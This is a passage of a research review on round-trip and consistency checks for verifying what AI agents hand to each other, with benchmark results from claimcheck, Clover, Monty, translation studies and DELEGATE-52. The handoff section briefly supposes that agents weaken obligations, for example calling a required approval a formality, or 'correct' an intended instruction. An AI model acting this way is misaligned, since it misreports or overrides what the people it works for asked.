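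The check takes two model calls. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 describes the specification in English without seeing the requirement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares that description with the requirement without seeing the specification. In the earlier array example, the faulty specification said that the result equals `a[0..a.Length - 1]`. In Dafny, a range includes its start position but excludes its end position, so this one drops the last element. The correct range was `a[1..]`. The English description makes this error obvious, although it is easy to miss in code.

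### Results against a direct judge

The benchmark's score is *macro recall*, the average of the acceptance rate on sound pairs and the detection rate. A judge that gives the same answer every time scores 50. Amster and colleagues compared claimcheck with two direct judges, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The plain judge received the requirement and the specification and answered yes or no. The informed judge also received the list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch that claimcheck's comparator uses.

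| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Informed direct judge | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, comparator also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck beat the plain judge by 8.2 to 9.8 points and the informed judge by 4.2 to 6.0. Roughly half of its advantage over the plain judge therefore came from the list, which costs almost nothing to add to a direct judge's prompt.

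Most of the remaining gain came from fewer false alarms. On Dafny, the false-alarm rate fell from 14.4% with the informed judge to 8.3% with claimcheck, and the detection rate rose slightly, from 92.3% to 94.5%. On Lean, the false-alarm rate fell from about 30% to 13%, but the detection rate also fell, from 95.9% to 88.4%. Claimcheck raised about 105 fewer false alarms on the Lean pairs but missed about 50 more faults, so an operator who fears a missed fault much more than a wasted review might reasonably prefer the informed judge there. Detection may have fallen because the Lean set includes shifted numbers and loosened inequalities, which are easy to lose in an English description, but the published results do not break detection down by type of fault.

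The Isabelle and Rocq parts of the benchmark are also fairly easy. Negated statements make up 92% of the faulty pairs in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and almost any judge will notice that a statement claims the opposite of what the problem asks. The Lean and Dafny results are a better measure of detection because the faults there vary more in difficulty.

### What each part of the check contributes

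Amster and colleagues then removed or changed parts of claimcheck one at a time. To test the back-translation, they started from the version whose comparator also sees the specification, because a comparator with neither text would have had nothing to read. Without the back-translation, this version lost 2.8 to 6.0 points and fell below the informed direct judge in all four languages. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so the English description itself had improved the results.

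When the return step could see the requirement, the detection rate fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while the false-alarm rate stayed level or improved. Macro recall fell only modestly because it averages these two effects. An operator who uses the check mainly to catch faults therefore has a stronger reason to hide the requirement from the return step than the drop in macro recall would indicate.

Showing the specification to the comparator also lowered the average, this time because it rejected more sound pairs. The false-alarm rate rose by about 10 to 12 points in the three mathematical languages and by 2.8 points in Dafny. This rise and the smaller drop in the average together imply that the comparator caught a few more faults in the mathematical languages. Whether to hide the specification from the comparator therefore depends on how many false alarms are acceptable, whereas blinding the return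 step protects detection.

The list of harmless rewrites describes many of the same rewrites as the controls, so it could have worked as an answer key. In a further test, removing some of those rewrites from the list changed macro recall by at most 0.8 points.

### How the gain shrinks with a stronger judge

The same experiment with other judges gave very different results. Claude Haiku 4.5 still wrote the back-translations, but each of four models in turn served as the direct judge and as the comparator. These are the scores on the Lean pairs:

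| Judge and comparator | Plain direct judge | Informed direct judge | claimcheck, comparator also sees the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.7 | 55.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4 | 72.8 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was barely better than chance as a direct judge, and the round trip added more than 27 points. The model ran with its reasoning mode off, which may have made it unusually weak. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the round trip scored within a point of the informed judge in every language, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

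As an informed direct judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher in all four languages than the best version of claimcheck did with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An operator who can switch to a better judge may therefore gain more from that than from adding a round trip to a weaker one. The sweep tested only the version of claimcheck whose comparator also sees the specification, so it doesn't show whether the better version would still help a strong judge. But Gemini already scored 91 to 95 points as a plain judge, which left little room for improvement on these short specifications.

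### Mathesis: a test that the round trip lost

A year earlier, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, had found that a direct judge did better. They compared each method's verdicts with human labels on problems from China's national university entrance exam. Models had translated the problems into Lean, so the errors were the models' own rather than planted. DeepSeek-V3 filled every role.

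Their round trip followed a method from the Lean Workbook, a 2024 collection of formalised mathematics problems. Its makers translated each Lean statement back into English, asked a model whether the result posed the same problem as the original English, and kept only the statements that matched. *FMC* (2025) describes a similar filter, but when a statement fails Lean's syntax check or the comparison, the pipeline adds the reason to the prompt and the model tries again. Filters like these can clean up a dataset, but they yield a detection rate only if someone also labels the items they discard.

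Yu and colleagues report three measures. *Precision* is the share of a method's positive verdicts that are correct, *recall* is the share of all actual positives that it finds, and *F1* combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| Clause-by-clause direct judge | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

The paper is inconsistent about what counts as a positive. In one passage, the round trip's low recall means that it failed to find faulty statements, but in another, a false positive is a faulty statement that passes. If positives are faulty statements, the round trip missed half of them and clearly did worse. If positives are sound statements, it rejected half of them but let few faulty ones through. The second reading fits better with the fact that direct judges usually accept too much.

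On that second reading, the choice of score explains part of the disagreement with claimcheck. F1 does not count correct rejections of faulty statements. Suppose 73% of the test statements were sound. A judge that accepted everything would have 100% recall and 73% precision, the same as the direct judge in the table, without detecting any faults. Its macro recall would be 50, and the round trip's would be about 70. The round trip has higher macro recall if more than about 60% of the statements were sound. Below that share, the direct judge scores higher on both measures.

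Even so, the Mathesis round trip did poorly in rejecting half of the sound statements, while claimcheck rejected only 8% to 22%. The paper doesn't include the round-trip prompt, so the return step may have seen the original problem. This lack of blinding is unlikely to explain the rejections, because it made the check more lenient in claimcheck, and the Mathesis round trip was too strict.

The choice of models is a more plausible explanation. Weak judges gained the most from the round trip in claimcheck, but a different model always wrote the back-translation for them. DeepSeek-V3 wrote its own, and each garbled back-translation of a sound statement could cause a false alarm. The exam problems also tend to be long, with several conditions and sometimes new definitions, so there is more room for harmless differences in wording. A comparator without guidance on which differences to ignore would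 probably flag many of them.

The direct judges also differed, since the one in *Mathesis* was told to split each problem into parts, match them and reason step by step, while claimcheck's plain judge gave only a yes or no. The best method in the *Mathesis* comparison splits the check further and uses no round trip. One model call lists the conditions and conclusions in the problem, and another rates how well the Lean statement expresses each of them. A single major inconsistency reduces the whole score to zero. Amster and colleagues did not test claimcheck against a direct judge that works through the requirement piece by piece, and some of its advantage might disappear against one.

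### Clover: one item, six checks

An earlier paper, *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 and Dafny to check small programs, each with code, an English description and a formal specification. Dafny checked that the code met the specification. In each of five other checks, GPT-4 rebuilt one of these three components from another, and a comparator decided whether the new version matched the original. A program had to pass all six checks.

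The test set had 60 sound programs and 240 faulty variants. Clover accepted 45 of the sound programs with one attempt per check and 52 with ten. None of the faulty variants passed all six checks in either case. But individual checks missed many of them, as a comparison of the two checks between the description and the specification shows.

| Check | Comparator | Detection, one attempt | Detection, ten attempts | False alarms, one attempt | False alarms, ten attempts |
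|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the description from the specification | GPT-4 | 55% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Rebuild the specification from the description | Dafny proof | 92% | 85% | 15% | 12% |

Sun and colleagues report that the GPT-4 comparator often overlooked missing or added information unless the two descriptions directly contradicted each other. The Dafny proof caught far more discrepancies because it accepts only logically equivalent specifications. However, it also rejected correct programs when GPT-4 made mistakes in Dafny's syntax.

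Extra attempts lowered detection because an item passed a check if any one of the ten attempts produced a match. This made sound items less likely to fail because of a bad return step, but it also made faulty items more likely to pass. Retrying a failed cycle check until it passes has the same two effects.

claimcheck's Dafny pairs come from nearly the same programs, which allows a rough comparison over time. On the three kinds of fault that the two tests share, Clover's check with the GPT-4 comparator caught 60% and claimcheck caught 94.5%. Both hide the original text from the return step, so the improvement probably comes from newer models and from a comparator with more specific instructions.

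Clover reports only whether an item passed, but the pattern of failed checks can help locate the fault by pointing to the component those checks share, much as overlapping loops do among agents. When the researchers damaged only the English description, two checks that use it, one with the code and one with the specification, each flagged 57 of 60 items. When they damaged only the specification, the check comparing the code with the description flagged none of the 60, and the check that rebuilt the specification from the description flagged all of them.

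Clover also found faults that nobody had planted. Of 33 suitable programs from another research group's dataset, it accepted 24, all correct, and rejected nine. Six of the nine were faulty, mostly because the description contradicted the conditions in the specification. These are still simple programs, and Sun and colleagues did not compare Clover with a direct judge.

### A solver as comparator

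Clover's results suggest that a formal comparator is worth having wherever the content allows one. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* bases its check on a solver, a program that can determine whether two logical formulas are equivalent. A model turns a rule from Texas traffic or wildlife law into a formula, describes that formula in English and then turns the description into a second formula. The solver compares the two formulas in under a second. The study covers 227 rules and shows how such a check behaves on real text, but it has no planted errors, so it cannot provide a detection rate.

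The solver compares formulas reliably, but it can't compare a formula with the law itself. The loop must therefore start from the first formula, so it can miss a condition that the first step drops, just as the payment loop can when it starts from the policy agent's instruction. Such a loop mainly tests the later steps, and when those steps work well, an error in the first is harder to detect.

A small human review is consistent with this. One of the researchers judged 25 first formulas against the original rules without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 whose loop had closed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor flaw. Of the 11 whose loop had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor flaws. Most of the failures therefore arose after a correct first step. Even so, flaws were more common among the failures, perhaps because rules that are hard to formalise once are also hard to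 describe and formalise again.

The model that diagnoses a mismatch checks the three steps in order and identifies the first faulty one. Another model call repairs that step, the pipeline redoes everything after it, and the solver compares the formulas again. This process runs for up to three rounds. With Claude Opus 4.6 in every role, the share of traffic rules for which the formulas matched rose from 44.7% to 85.3%. This increase shows that the formulas agree more often, but it does not establish that more of them are correct.

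Diagnosis was the unreliable part. GPT-5.2 blamed the first step in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. When the researchers removed the instruction to examine the steps in order, it blamed the first step in only 9% and 16% of first-round diagnoses. Its original answers had evidently depended more on the prompt than on the evidence. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the share of traffic rules that closed rose from 82.7% to 90.7%. The human reviewer agreed with Claude's choice of step in seven of 11 cases, so even Claude's diagnoses need checking before an operator assigns blame.

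For 26 rules, there was at least one model for which no repair method closed the loop. Several of these rules contained exceptions. The English description restated the exception as a positive rule, and the next formula then reversed its meaning. Others had a numerical limit that depended on another condition, and the pipeline often dropped that dependency. Both structures are common in company policies, for example in a payment limit that applies only to approved suppliers.

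### Comparing clause by clause

A comparator can also locate a fault by matching the texts clause by clause. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, built a tool called Monty that turns English statements about Java methods into conditions that a program can test. A model drafts five candidate conditions and translates each back into English. The comparator then looks for clauses that the back-translation omits, or adds with no basis in the original. It gives a score from −1 to 1. Monty averages eight such scores for each candidate and drops those with an average below 0.6.

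One of the 541 test statements concerns inserting an element into a list at a valid position. One candidate required the position to be less than the length of the list, which excludes adding an element at the end. The back-translation revealed this, and the candidate scored 0.525. Another candidate could crash if the inserted element was empty. Its back-translation described the element at the position as one that "equals the inserted element", which matched the original, and it received a perfect score. Monty caught that fault by running the code on generated inputs. The back-translation was fair, but English does not normally distinguish a comparison that can handle an empty value from one that cannot.

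Used as a filter on the main dataset, with the open-weight model GPT-oss, the comparison kept 99.2% of the correct candidates, and 88.1% of the candidates it kept were correct. On deliberately wrong statements, which the tool should translate as written, only 61.6% of the candidates it kept were correct. Liu and colleagues note that models tend to favor conditions that look valid for the code, even when those conditions don't match the English statement. An agent might "correct" an unusual but intended instruction in the same way.

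Monty's tests also include a comparison with a direct judge, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Direct judge | 0.622 |
| Simple round trip | 0.610 |
| Clause-by-clause round trip, no code context | 0.618 |
| Clause-by-clause round trip with code context | 0.659 |

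A round trip alone gave no advantage here. The full version did better than the direct judge, which also had the code context, but only slightly, and not on every dataset. On the statements about faulty code, the direct judge scored 0.571 and the full version 0.510. The round trip also may not have been blind, because the printed prompts use the same placeholder for the code in the drafting and return steps, and in the drafting step that code contains the original statement.

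The complete tool, including the tests on generated inputs, again helped a strong model less. On a subset of 96 tasks, the share of returned answers that were correct rose from 75.0% to 88.9% for a relatively small model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and from 90.6% to 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. The small model's whole improvement came from withholding doubtful answers. It returned 72 correct answers with or without the tool, but the total number of answers it returned fell from 96 to 81 with the tool.

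### From specifications to handoffs

These results apply best to handoffs in which an agent turns prose into something formal, such as a payment order, a database query or a configuration file. Such output has a definite meaning, which the return step can put into prose and compare with the instruction. Models are also relatively good at turning formal language into prose. Amster and colleagues cite an early observation that OpenAI's Codex model translated Isabelle into English far more reliably than English into Isabelle.

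Many handoffs go from prose to prose, where the case for these checks is weaker. Much of claimcheck's advantage seems to come from replacing a comparison between English and code with one between two English texts. When one agent sends another a written plan, the instruction and the plan are already both in English. A blind restatement might still help by keeping the comparator from reading the plan in light of the instruction, but none of these studies tested that.

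Length is another difference. Each specification in these tests is a single contract or theorem, short enough for a model to compare every detail with the requirement. A back-translation of a 20-page plan would have to be very long or leave things out. If it left things out, the comparator would have to determine whether the return step or the agent had omitted them. Clover's GPT-4 comparator overlooked omissions even in descriptions of textbook programs. Newer comparators do better on short texts, but the studies give no detection rates for long ones.

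The faults differ as well. A reversed inequality or a negated theorem has a clear location and effect. Agents also weaken obligations, for example by calling a required approval a formality, and formal specifications have few equivalents of that change. Sound handoffs also don't preserve the meaning exactly, as the controls in claimcheck do. A good plan adds dates and leaves out background, so a comparator that tests for exact equivalence would probably raise more false alarms on it. In claimcheck, 43% of the pairs were faulty. Where faults are much rarer, false alarms will make up a larger share of flags.

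An operator can reduce this uncertainty by repeating claimcheck's design on stored handoffs from their own pipeline. The operator would plant the kinds of fault that would do serious damage there, add harmless rewrites as controls, and give a direct judge the same model and guidance as the cycle check's comparator. The controls are needed because a check could otherwise score well by detecting any edit, harmful or not. Giving the judge the same guidance keeps the operator from mistaking the benefit of a better prompt for the benefit of a round trip.

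## Studies of whether consistency tracks correctness

Studies that plant errors test how a check handles faults that researchers chose. Other studies score the consistency of models' unaltered output and compare that score with an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings. They usually report a *correlation*, which is 1 when two measures rise together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises. The high correlations mostly come from comparing whole systems. The evidence is much weaker for judging a single message, which is what an operator has to do.

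### The dispute over machine translation

Somers argued in 2005 that translating a text into another language and back was a poor way to judge the quality of machine translation, and the method fell out of favour. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) attributes this verdict largely to the metric used to compare texts. Early studies used BLEU, which counts the short word sequences two texts share, and found that the overlap between an original and its returned version barely tracked the overlap between the forward translation and a human one.

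BLEU penalises harmless rewording. In one of Moon and colleagues' examples, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" became "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately" after translation into German and back. BLEU ranked this 1,947th out of 1,997 round trips. BERTScore, which compares words using numerical representations of their meaning in context, ranked it 1,033rd.

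Zhuo and colleagues (2023) found another reason why round-trip scores had not tracked forward translation quality, which Kopanov and Atanasova (2026) summarise in *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation*. Older statistical systems often copied words into the output instead of translating them. A copied word returns unchanged, so it scored perfectly even though it was never translated. Once Zhuo and colleagues controlled for copying, round-trip scores did correlate with the quality of the forward translation.

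Moon and colleagues repeated the test with systems from a 2019 translation competition, whose organisers had collected human ratings. They used Google Translate for the return step. The table gives the correlation across systems between each automatic score and the human ratings.

| Direction | Systems | Round trip, BLEU | Round trip, BERTScore | BLEU against a human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
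| English to German | 22 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| English to Czech | 11 | −0.63 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| English to Chinese | 12 | −0.60 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| German to English | 16 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

With BLEU as the comparator, the Czech systems that people rated highest tended to get the lowest round-trip scores. Scoring the same translations with BERTScore made the correlation positive. For statistical systems from 2012, BERTScore raised the English–Czech correlation from 0.26 to 0.62, so the comparator was a large part of the reason for the weak correlation in older systems too.

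Moon and colleagues only partly restored the case for round trips. The correlation for Chinese was close to zero, and the average over all eight directions out of English was 0.65, compared with 0.91 for BLEU scored against human translations. The correlations also generally fell to near or below zero when only the best few systems were kept, which suggests that round trips separate good systems from bad ones more easily than they separate good systems from each other.

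The BERTScore correlation stayed between 0.79 and 0.96 across eight German–English systems used for the return step, so the choice of system mattered less than critics had feared. The system with the highest BLEU score was not the most useful for checking. Moon and colleagues suspect that some return systems repaired errors, for example when the forward step shortened "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim" and the return step restored the full name.

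### From ranking systems to judging sentences

For individual English–German sentences, the figure of 0.95 falls to 0.19, though the two numbers are different statistics, so the drop is not quite as steep as it looks. The sentence figure is the share of translation pairs that the score ranks in the same order as the human raters, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. A value of 0.19 therefore means that the round-trip score matched the raters' preference about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. From German to English, the value was −0.09, or about 46%. Other automatic scores are also weak on single sentences. BLEU, calculated against a human translation, reached only 0.25 for English–German, or about 62%.

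Averaging explains much of the gap between system-level and sentence-level correlations. Suppose that average quality varies across systems with a standard deviation of one point, that sentence quality varies within each system by the same amount, and that the round trip adds a random error with a standard deviation of five points to each sentence's score. The correlation between score and quality for single sentences is then √(2/27), or 0.27. If a researcher averages 1,000 sentences per system, the error in each average shrinks to 5/√1000, or 0.16 points, and the correlation across systems rises to 0.99, while the correlation for single sentences stays at 0.27.

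Some of that error comes from the languages themselves. As *SemMT* (2020) explains, Chinese and Japanese nouns have the same form in the singular and the plural. "Pay the invoice" may come back as "pay the invoices" even though neither translation contains a mistake.

It is also hard to predict which languages suit the method. *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (Crone, Power and Weldon, 2021) compared sentences with their round-trip translations by closeness in meaning. According to Kopanov and Atanasova, the scores correlated weakly with human judgments for English–German and moderately for English–Chinese. Moon and colleagues had found the reverse across systems, with a strong correlation for German and almost none for Chinese. An operator therefore cannot safely rely on a correlation from another study, even for the same language pair.

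### Tests on recent translation models

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* reports the highest correlation for recent models. Its round-trip scores in seven languages had a rank correlation of 0.94 with user ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Two popular multilingual benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, had correlations of −0.09 and −0.26 with the same ratings.

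This comparison covers only six entries: Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without extended reasoning. With six entries, a rank correlation of 0.94 means the two rankings differ by a single swap between neighbours. LMArena voters judge whole answers, so their ratings reflect helpfulness and style as well as command of the language. The result supports using round trips to compare models, but it does not show whether a low score on a particular passage indicates a bad translation.

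*M-GATE* suggests that a good translator may not be a good checker. It tested 53 models on round trips and on spotting grammatical errors, using sentences that linguists wrote and selected for difficulty. The two abilities correlated only moderately. Models that translated competently were often close to chance at spotting errors, and the best scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models mostly erred by accepting faulty sentences. Translation scores also correlated strongly (0.86) with each language's share of a large collection of web text, so a threshold tuned on German will probably flag far more items in Kinyarwanda.

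Kopanov and Atanasova looked more closely at the comparator. They used 200 English passages of 200 to 250 words, written by two language models in ten genres, from news to contracts. Google Translate, accessed through an unofficial library, and three small language models translated the passages into Bulgarian and back ten times. All four systems also translated the passages through Bulgarian and Russian, and two of them used further routes involving Russian and Chinese. The table shows the Bulgarian results after the tenth round trip for the passages written by Qwen 2.5. xCOMET is a model trained on human ratings of translations, and SBERT measures how close whole texts are in meaning.

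| Translator | xCOMET | SBERT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.979 | 0.656 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.591 | 0.968 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.559 | 0.956 | 0.431 |
| Google Translate | 0.331 | 0.925 | 0.454 |

Google Translate scored higher than GPT-5-nano on BLEU but far lower on xCOMET. It kept more of the original word sequences but lost more of the meaning. The translators ranked in the same order on SBERT as on xCOMET, but all the SBERT scores were above 0.92, which leaves little room for a threshold between good and bad translations.

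All these scores compare the original English with the returned English. Kopanov and Atanasova did not rate the Bulgarian translations, so the study cannot show whether a poor round trip means a poor forward translation. Its most useful evidence comes from 54 pairs of original and returned texts that they read themselves. On one news passage, a nearly word-for-word copy and a version that changed "underestimate" to "overestimate" both scored only 0.012, largely because of formatting marks and proper names. A version that turned a system regulating the global climate into a "global air-conditioning system" scored −0.014.

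In legal text, by contrast, 10 of the 13 outputs that scored above 0.72 contained a change with legal consequences. One clause scored 0.817 although the translator had replaced "affiliates" with "subsidiaries", a narrower term that could reduce the protection the contract gives. In another clause, all four round trips by language models dropped "officers" from a list of people covered. A cycle check using xCOMET as its comparator would have passed these texts and flagged the harmless copy of the news story. Averaged over many passages, however, xCOMET ranked the four translators in the same order as the two researchers who read the texts.

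### Rebuilding code from its description

Code allows a stricter comparison because it can be run. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) proposed a measure called *round-trip correctness*. A model describes a piece of code in English, then writes new code from that description. Running the original code's tests on the new version checks whether it behaves the same way. Across models, the scores correlated strongly with results on established coding benchmarks, so the method can rank models on kinds of software that have no benchmark.

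Tests don't penalise rewording as BLEU does, since two functions can look entirely different and still pass. But tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to check. If no test includes a payment above the limit, the description can omit the limit and the regenerated code will still pass. As with any round trip, a match also doesn't show that the original was correct.

### Answers that change with the wording

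A model may answer a question correctly and then contradict itself when the question is reworded. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 families of logic questions, each with a base question and four rewordings. For example, one base question asks whether it is true that cats are mammals, and one of its rewordings asks whether it is *not* the case that it is *not* true. Some rewordings reverse the correct answer, so the model should reverse its answer too.

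| Model | Base questions correct | Families consistent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Accuracy on the base questions did not predict consistency. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 were equally accurate but 26 points apart in consistency, and the correlation across the seven rows works out to about −0.24. A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five questions correctly. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's failures came from logical changes. It answered both the base question and the rewording correctly in 98.7% of families when the rewording used the passive voice, but in 72.4% when it used the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is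 wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

These results also show how well such a test would detect wrong base answers. GPT-5.4-mini answered all but four of the 350 base questions correctly, yet 139 families were inconsistent, meaning that the base answer conflicted with the answer to at least one rewording. An operator who flagged every inconsistent family would therefore catch at most four wrong base answers and raise at least 135 false alarms. The conflicts are still informative about the model, which might well misread a company policy that used a double negative.

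A model can also be consistently wrong. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 was overcautious on the 50 families that tested words such as "all" and "some". It wrongly replied "cannot be determined" to 24 of the base questions and 38 of the double negatives, so it must have given the same wrong answer to both in at least 12 families. A check that compared only these two answers would catch at most half of the 24 wrong base answers and would flag at least 14 of the 26 correct ones. This was by far the model's worst category, but an operator without an answer key could not easily tell.

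### Consistent models and medical mistakes

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether more consistent models are more reliable in medicine and found the opposite. Such a link would have helped operators choose a model, even if inconsistency is a poor guide to errors in one answer. In the tests, a model must produce something with a stated property and then judge whether its output has that property. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question.

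One study scored ten models for consistency, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), and measured how often each repeated physician-confirmed mistakes from a collection of realistic clinical cases. After adjustment for accuracy on medical exam questions, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. An increase of 0.2 in consistency was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

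The pattern appeared only between models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared medical concepts within the same model, the coefficient for consistency fell from 1.116 to 0.147, too small to distinguish from zero. For instance, a model's consistency about triage did not indicate whether it would make mistakes about triage. An operator who has already chosen a model needs to know whether consistency tracks correctness within that model, and the study did not find a relationship in either direction.

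The result between models also calls for caution because it is observational and covers only ten models. Much of it depends on one test of whether a model will endorse an answer that it has supported with incomplete reasoning. A lenient model will approve almost anything, including its own work, so it will look consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate leniency from a stable grasp of a concept. This is a reason not to choose a return model or comparator for a cycle check simply because it tends to agree with itself.

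### Choosing the answer that best rebuilds the question

A weak signal can still help choose among several candidates. In the CCQA method, a small language model solves the same question five times. If at least three solutions agree, CCQA uses their answer. Otherwise, a separate model rebuilds the question from each solution, and CCQA picks the solution whose rebuilt question is most like the original. Kim and Yoon compare this with taking the most common answer when there is no majority.

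| Benchmark | Questions without a majority | Most common answer correct | CCQA's choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 36.5% | 19.2% | 22.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 21.3% | 26.5% | 28.7% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 5.8% | 36.9% | 48.0% |

CCQA rebuilds questions only in these cases, so its gain over a whole benchmark is small, about 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. The largest gain in the table, on StrategyQA, may come mainly from choosing complete solutions rather than from better reasoning. Five yes-or-no answers always produce a majority, so a StrategyQA question can lack one only when some solutions contain no usable answer.

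The method can also miss arithmetic errors. In one of Kim and Yoon's examples, a solution states that the father's strawberries weigh 11 pounds and that the two people's strawberries together weigh 30, then subtracts to get 19. If the solution had wrongly reached 18, it would still contain both facts from the question, and the rebuilt question could match the original exactly. The method is better at exposing solutions that misread or drop one of the facts.

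CCQA always returns one of its five candidates, even when all of them are wrong. On the GSM8K questions without a majority answer, it chose a wrong answer 78% of the time, perhaps in some cases because no candidate was correct. A cycle check at a handoff has a harder task, since it usually receives one message and must be able to reject it. It therefore needs a score that is low whenever the message is wrong, but Kim and Yoon tested only whether the score ranks a right answer above the wrong ones.

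## Simulations of long chains of edits, translations and paraphrases

A round trip tests one conversion and its reversal, but a document in a working pipeline may pass through dozens of steps. Errors too rare or too small to notice in one step could build up over many. To study this, researchers have models process the same content repeatedly, then measure how much of the original is left. These experiments do not give detection or false-alarm rates, because the researchers do not flag individual outputs and compare the flags with known faults.

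The most extensive study is by Laban and colleagues, whose benchmark, DELEGATE-52, appeared in April 2026. It contains 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment has a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and five to ten pairs of instructions. Each pair has one instruction to make an edit and one to reverse it.

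### A ledger through ten round trips

One accounting environment uses the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. Its edits include the split and merge by expense category described earlier, as well as splitting the ledger by the person reimbursed, converting the amounts to euros and rewriting the entries in the format of the bookkeeping program Beancount. The model also receives five documents it does not need, including a chart of accounts and an expense reimbursement policy. Laban and colleagues include such *distractors* because real project folders are full of irrelevant files.

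Each instruction goes to the model in a fresh session, so it can't look back at the original ledger when it merges the category files. The merged ledger then becomes the input for the next round trip, so damage carries over. After each round trip, a program compares the current ledger with the original and scores it, here from 0 to 100.

Suppose the ledger has 100 entries and the score counts the correct ones. If the model drops two entries in the first round trip and garbles three amounts in the second, the score falls to 98 and then to 95. A perfect third round trip leaves it at 95. The full test has ten round trips, or 20 edits. Most environments have fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so the test reuses the pairs in a new order.

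### Scores after 2 and 20 edits

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table gives average scores for the three strongest and four others.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
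| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost an average of 25 points over 20 edits, and all 19 models lost an average of 50. In a test of 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 and was still declining, though more slowly than at the start.

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten. An operator who chose between them using only a single round trip would have had no reason to expect that gap.

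Scores depended as much on the field as on the model. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Of the 19 models, 17 were ready for Python code, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose.

### A few large failures

Average scores fall smoothly, but individual documents tend to lose points in sudden large drops. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip. These failures account for 81% of the total loss for GPT-5.4 and for even more in most other models. Between failures, a model may reproduce a document almost perfectly several times in a row.

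With GPT-5.4, 13.9% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, and 55.2% had at least one by the tenth. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 6.5% and 38.1%. The stronger models did better mostly because they had critical failures less often and later. They made small errors about as often as weaker models.

This pattern makes long chains hard to predict from short ones. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models a yes-or-no vote that leans towards one answer and passes through L equally unreliable steps. If each step keeps a fraction γ of the lean and no agent adds new evidence, γ^L of the lean remains at the end. If document scores followed the same rule, GPT-5.4's score of 94.3 after one round trip would fall to about 56 after ten (100 × 0.943^10), but the actual score was 71.5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rule predicts 72 and the actual score was 80.9.

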